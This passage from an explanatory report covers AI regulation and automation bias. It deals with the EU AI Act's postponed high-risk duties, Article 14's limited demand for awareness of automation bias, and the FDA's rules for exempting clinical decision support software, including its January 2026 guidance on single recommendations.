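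These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set their start date as August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

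Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires awareness of automation bias, which is a modest requirement. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, teaching people about the bias helped only partly. The article does not require experts to record a view before seeing the model's output, or hospitals to count how often experts switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it.

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as AI that reads X-rays or mammograms.

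The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Clinicians who see a single recommendation have no alternatives to compare it with, so a judgement they made before seeing it becomes more useful as a check. The guidance lets hospitals decide whether clinicians must record that judgement.
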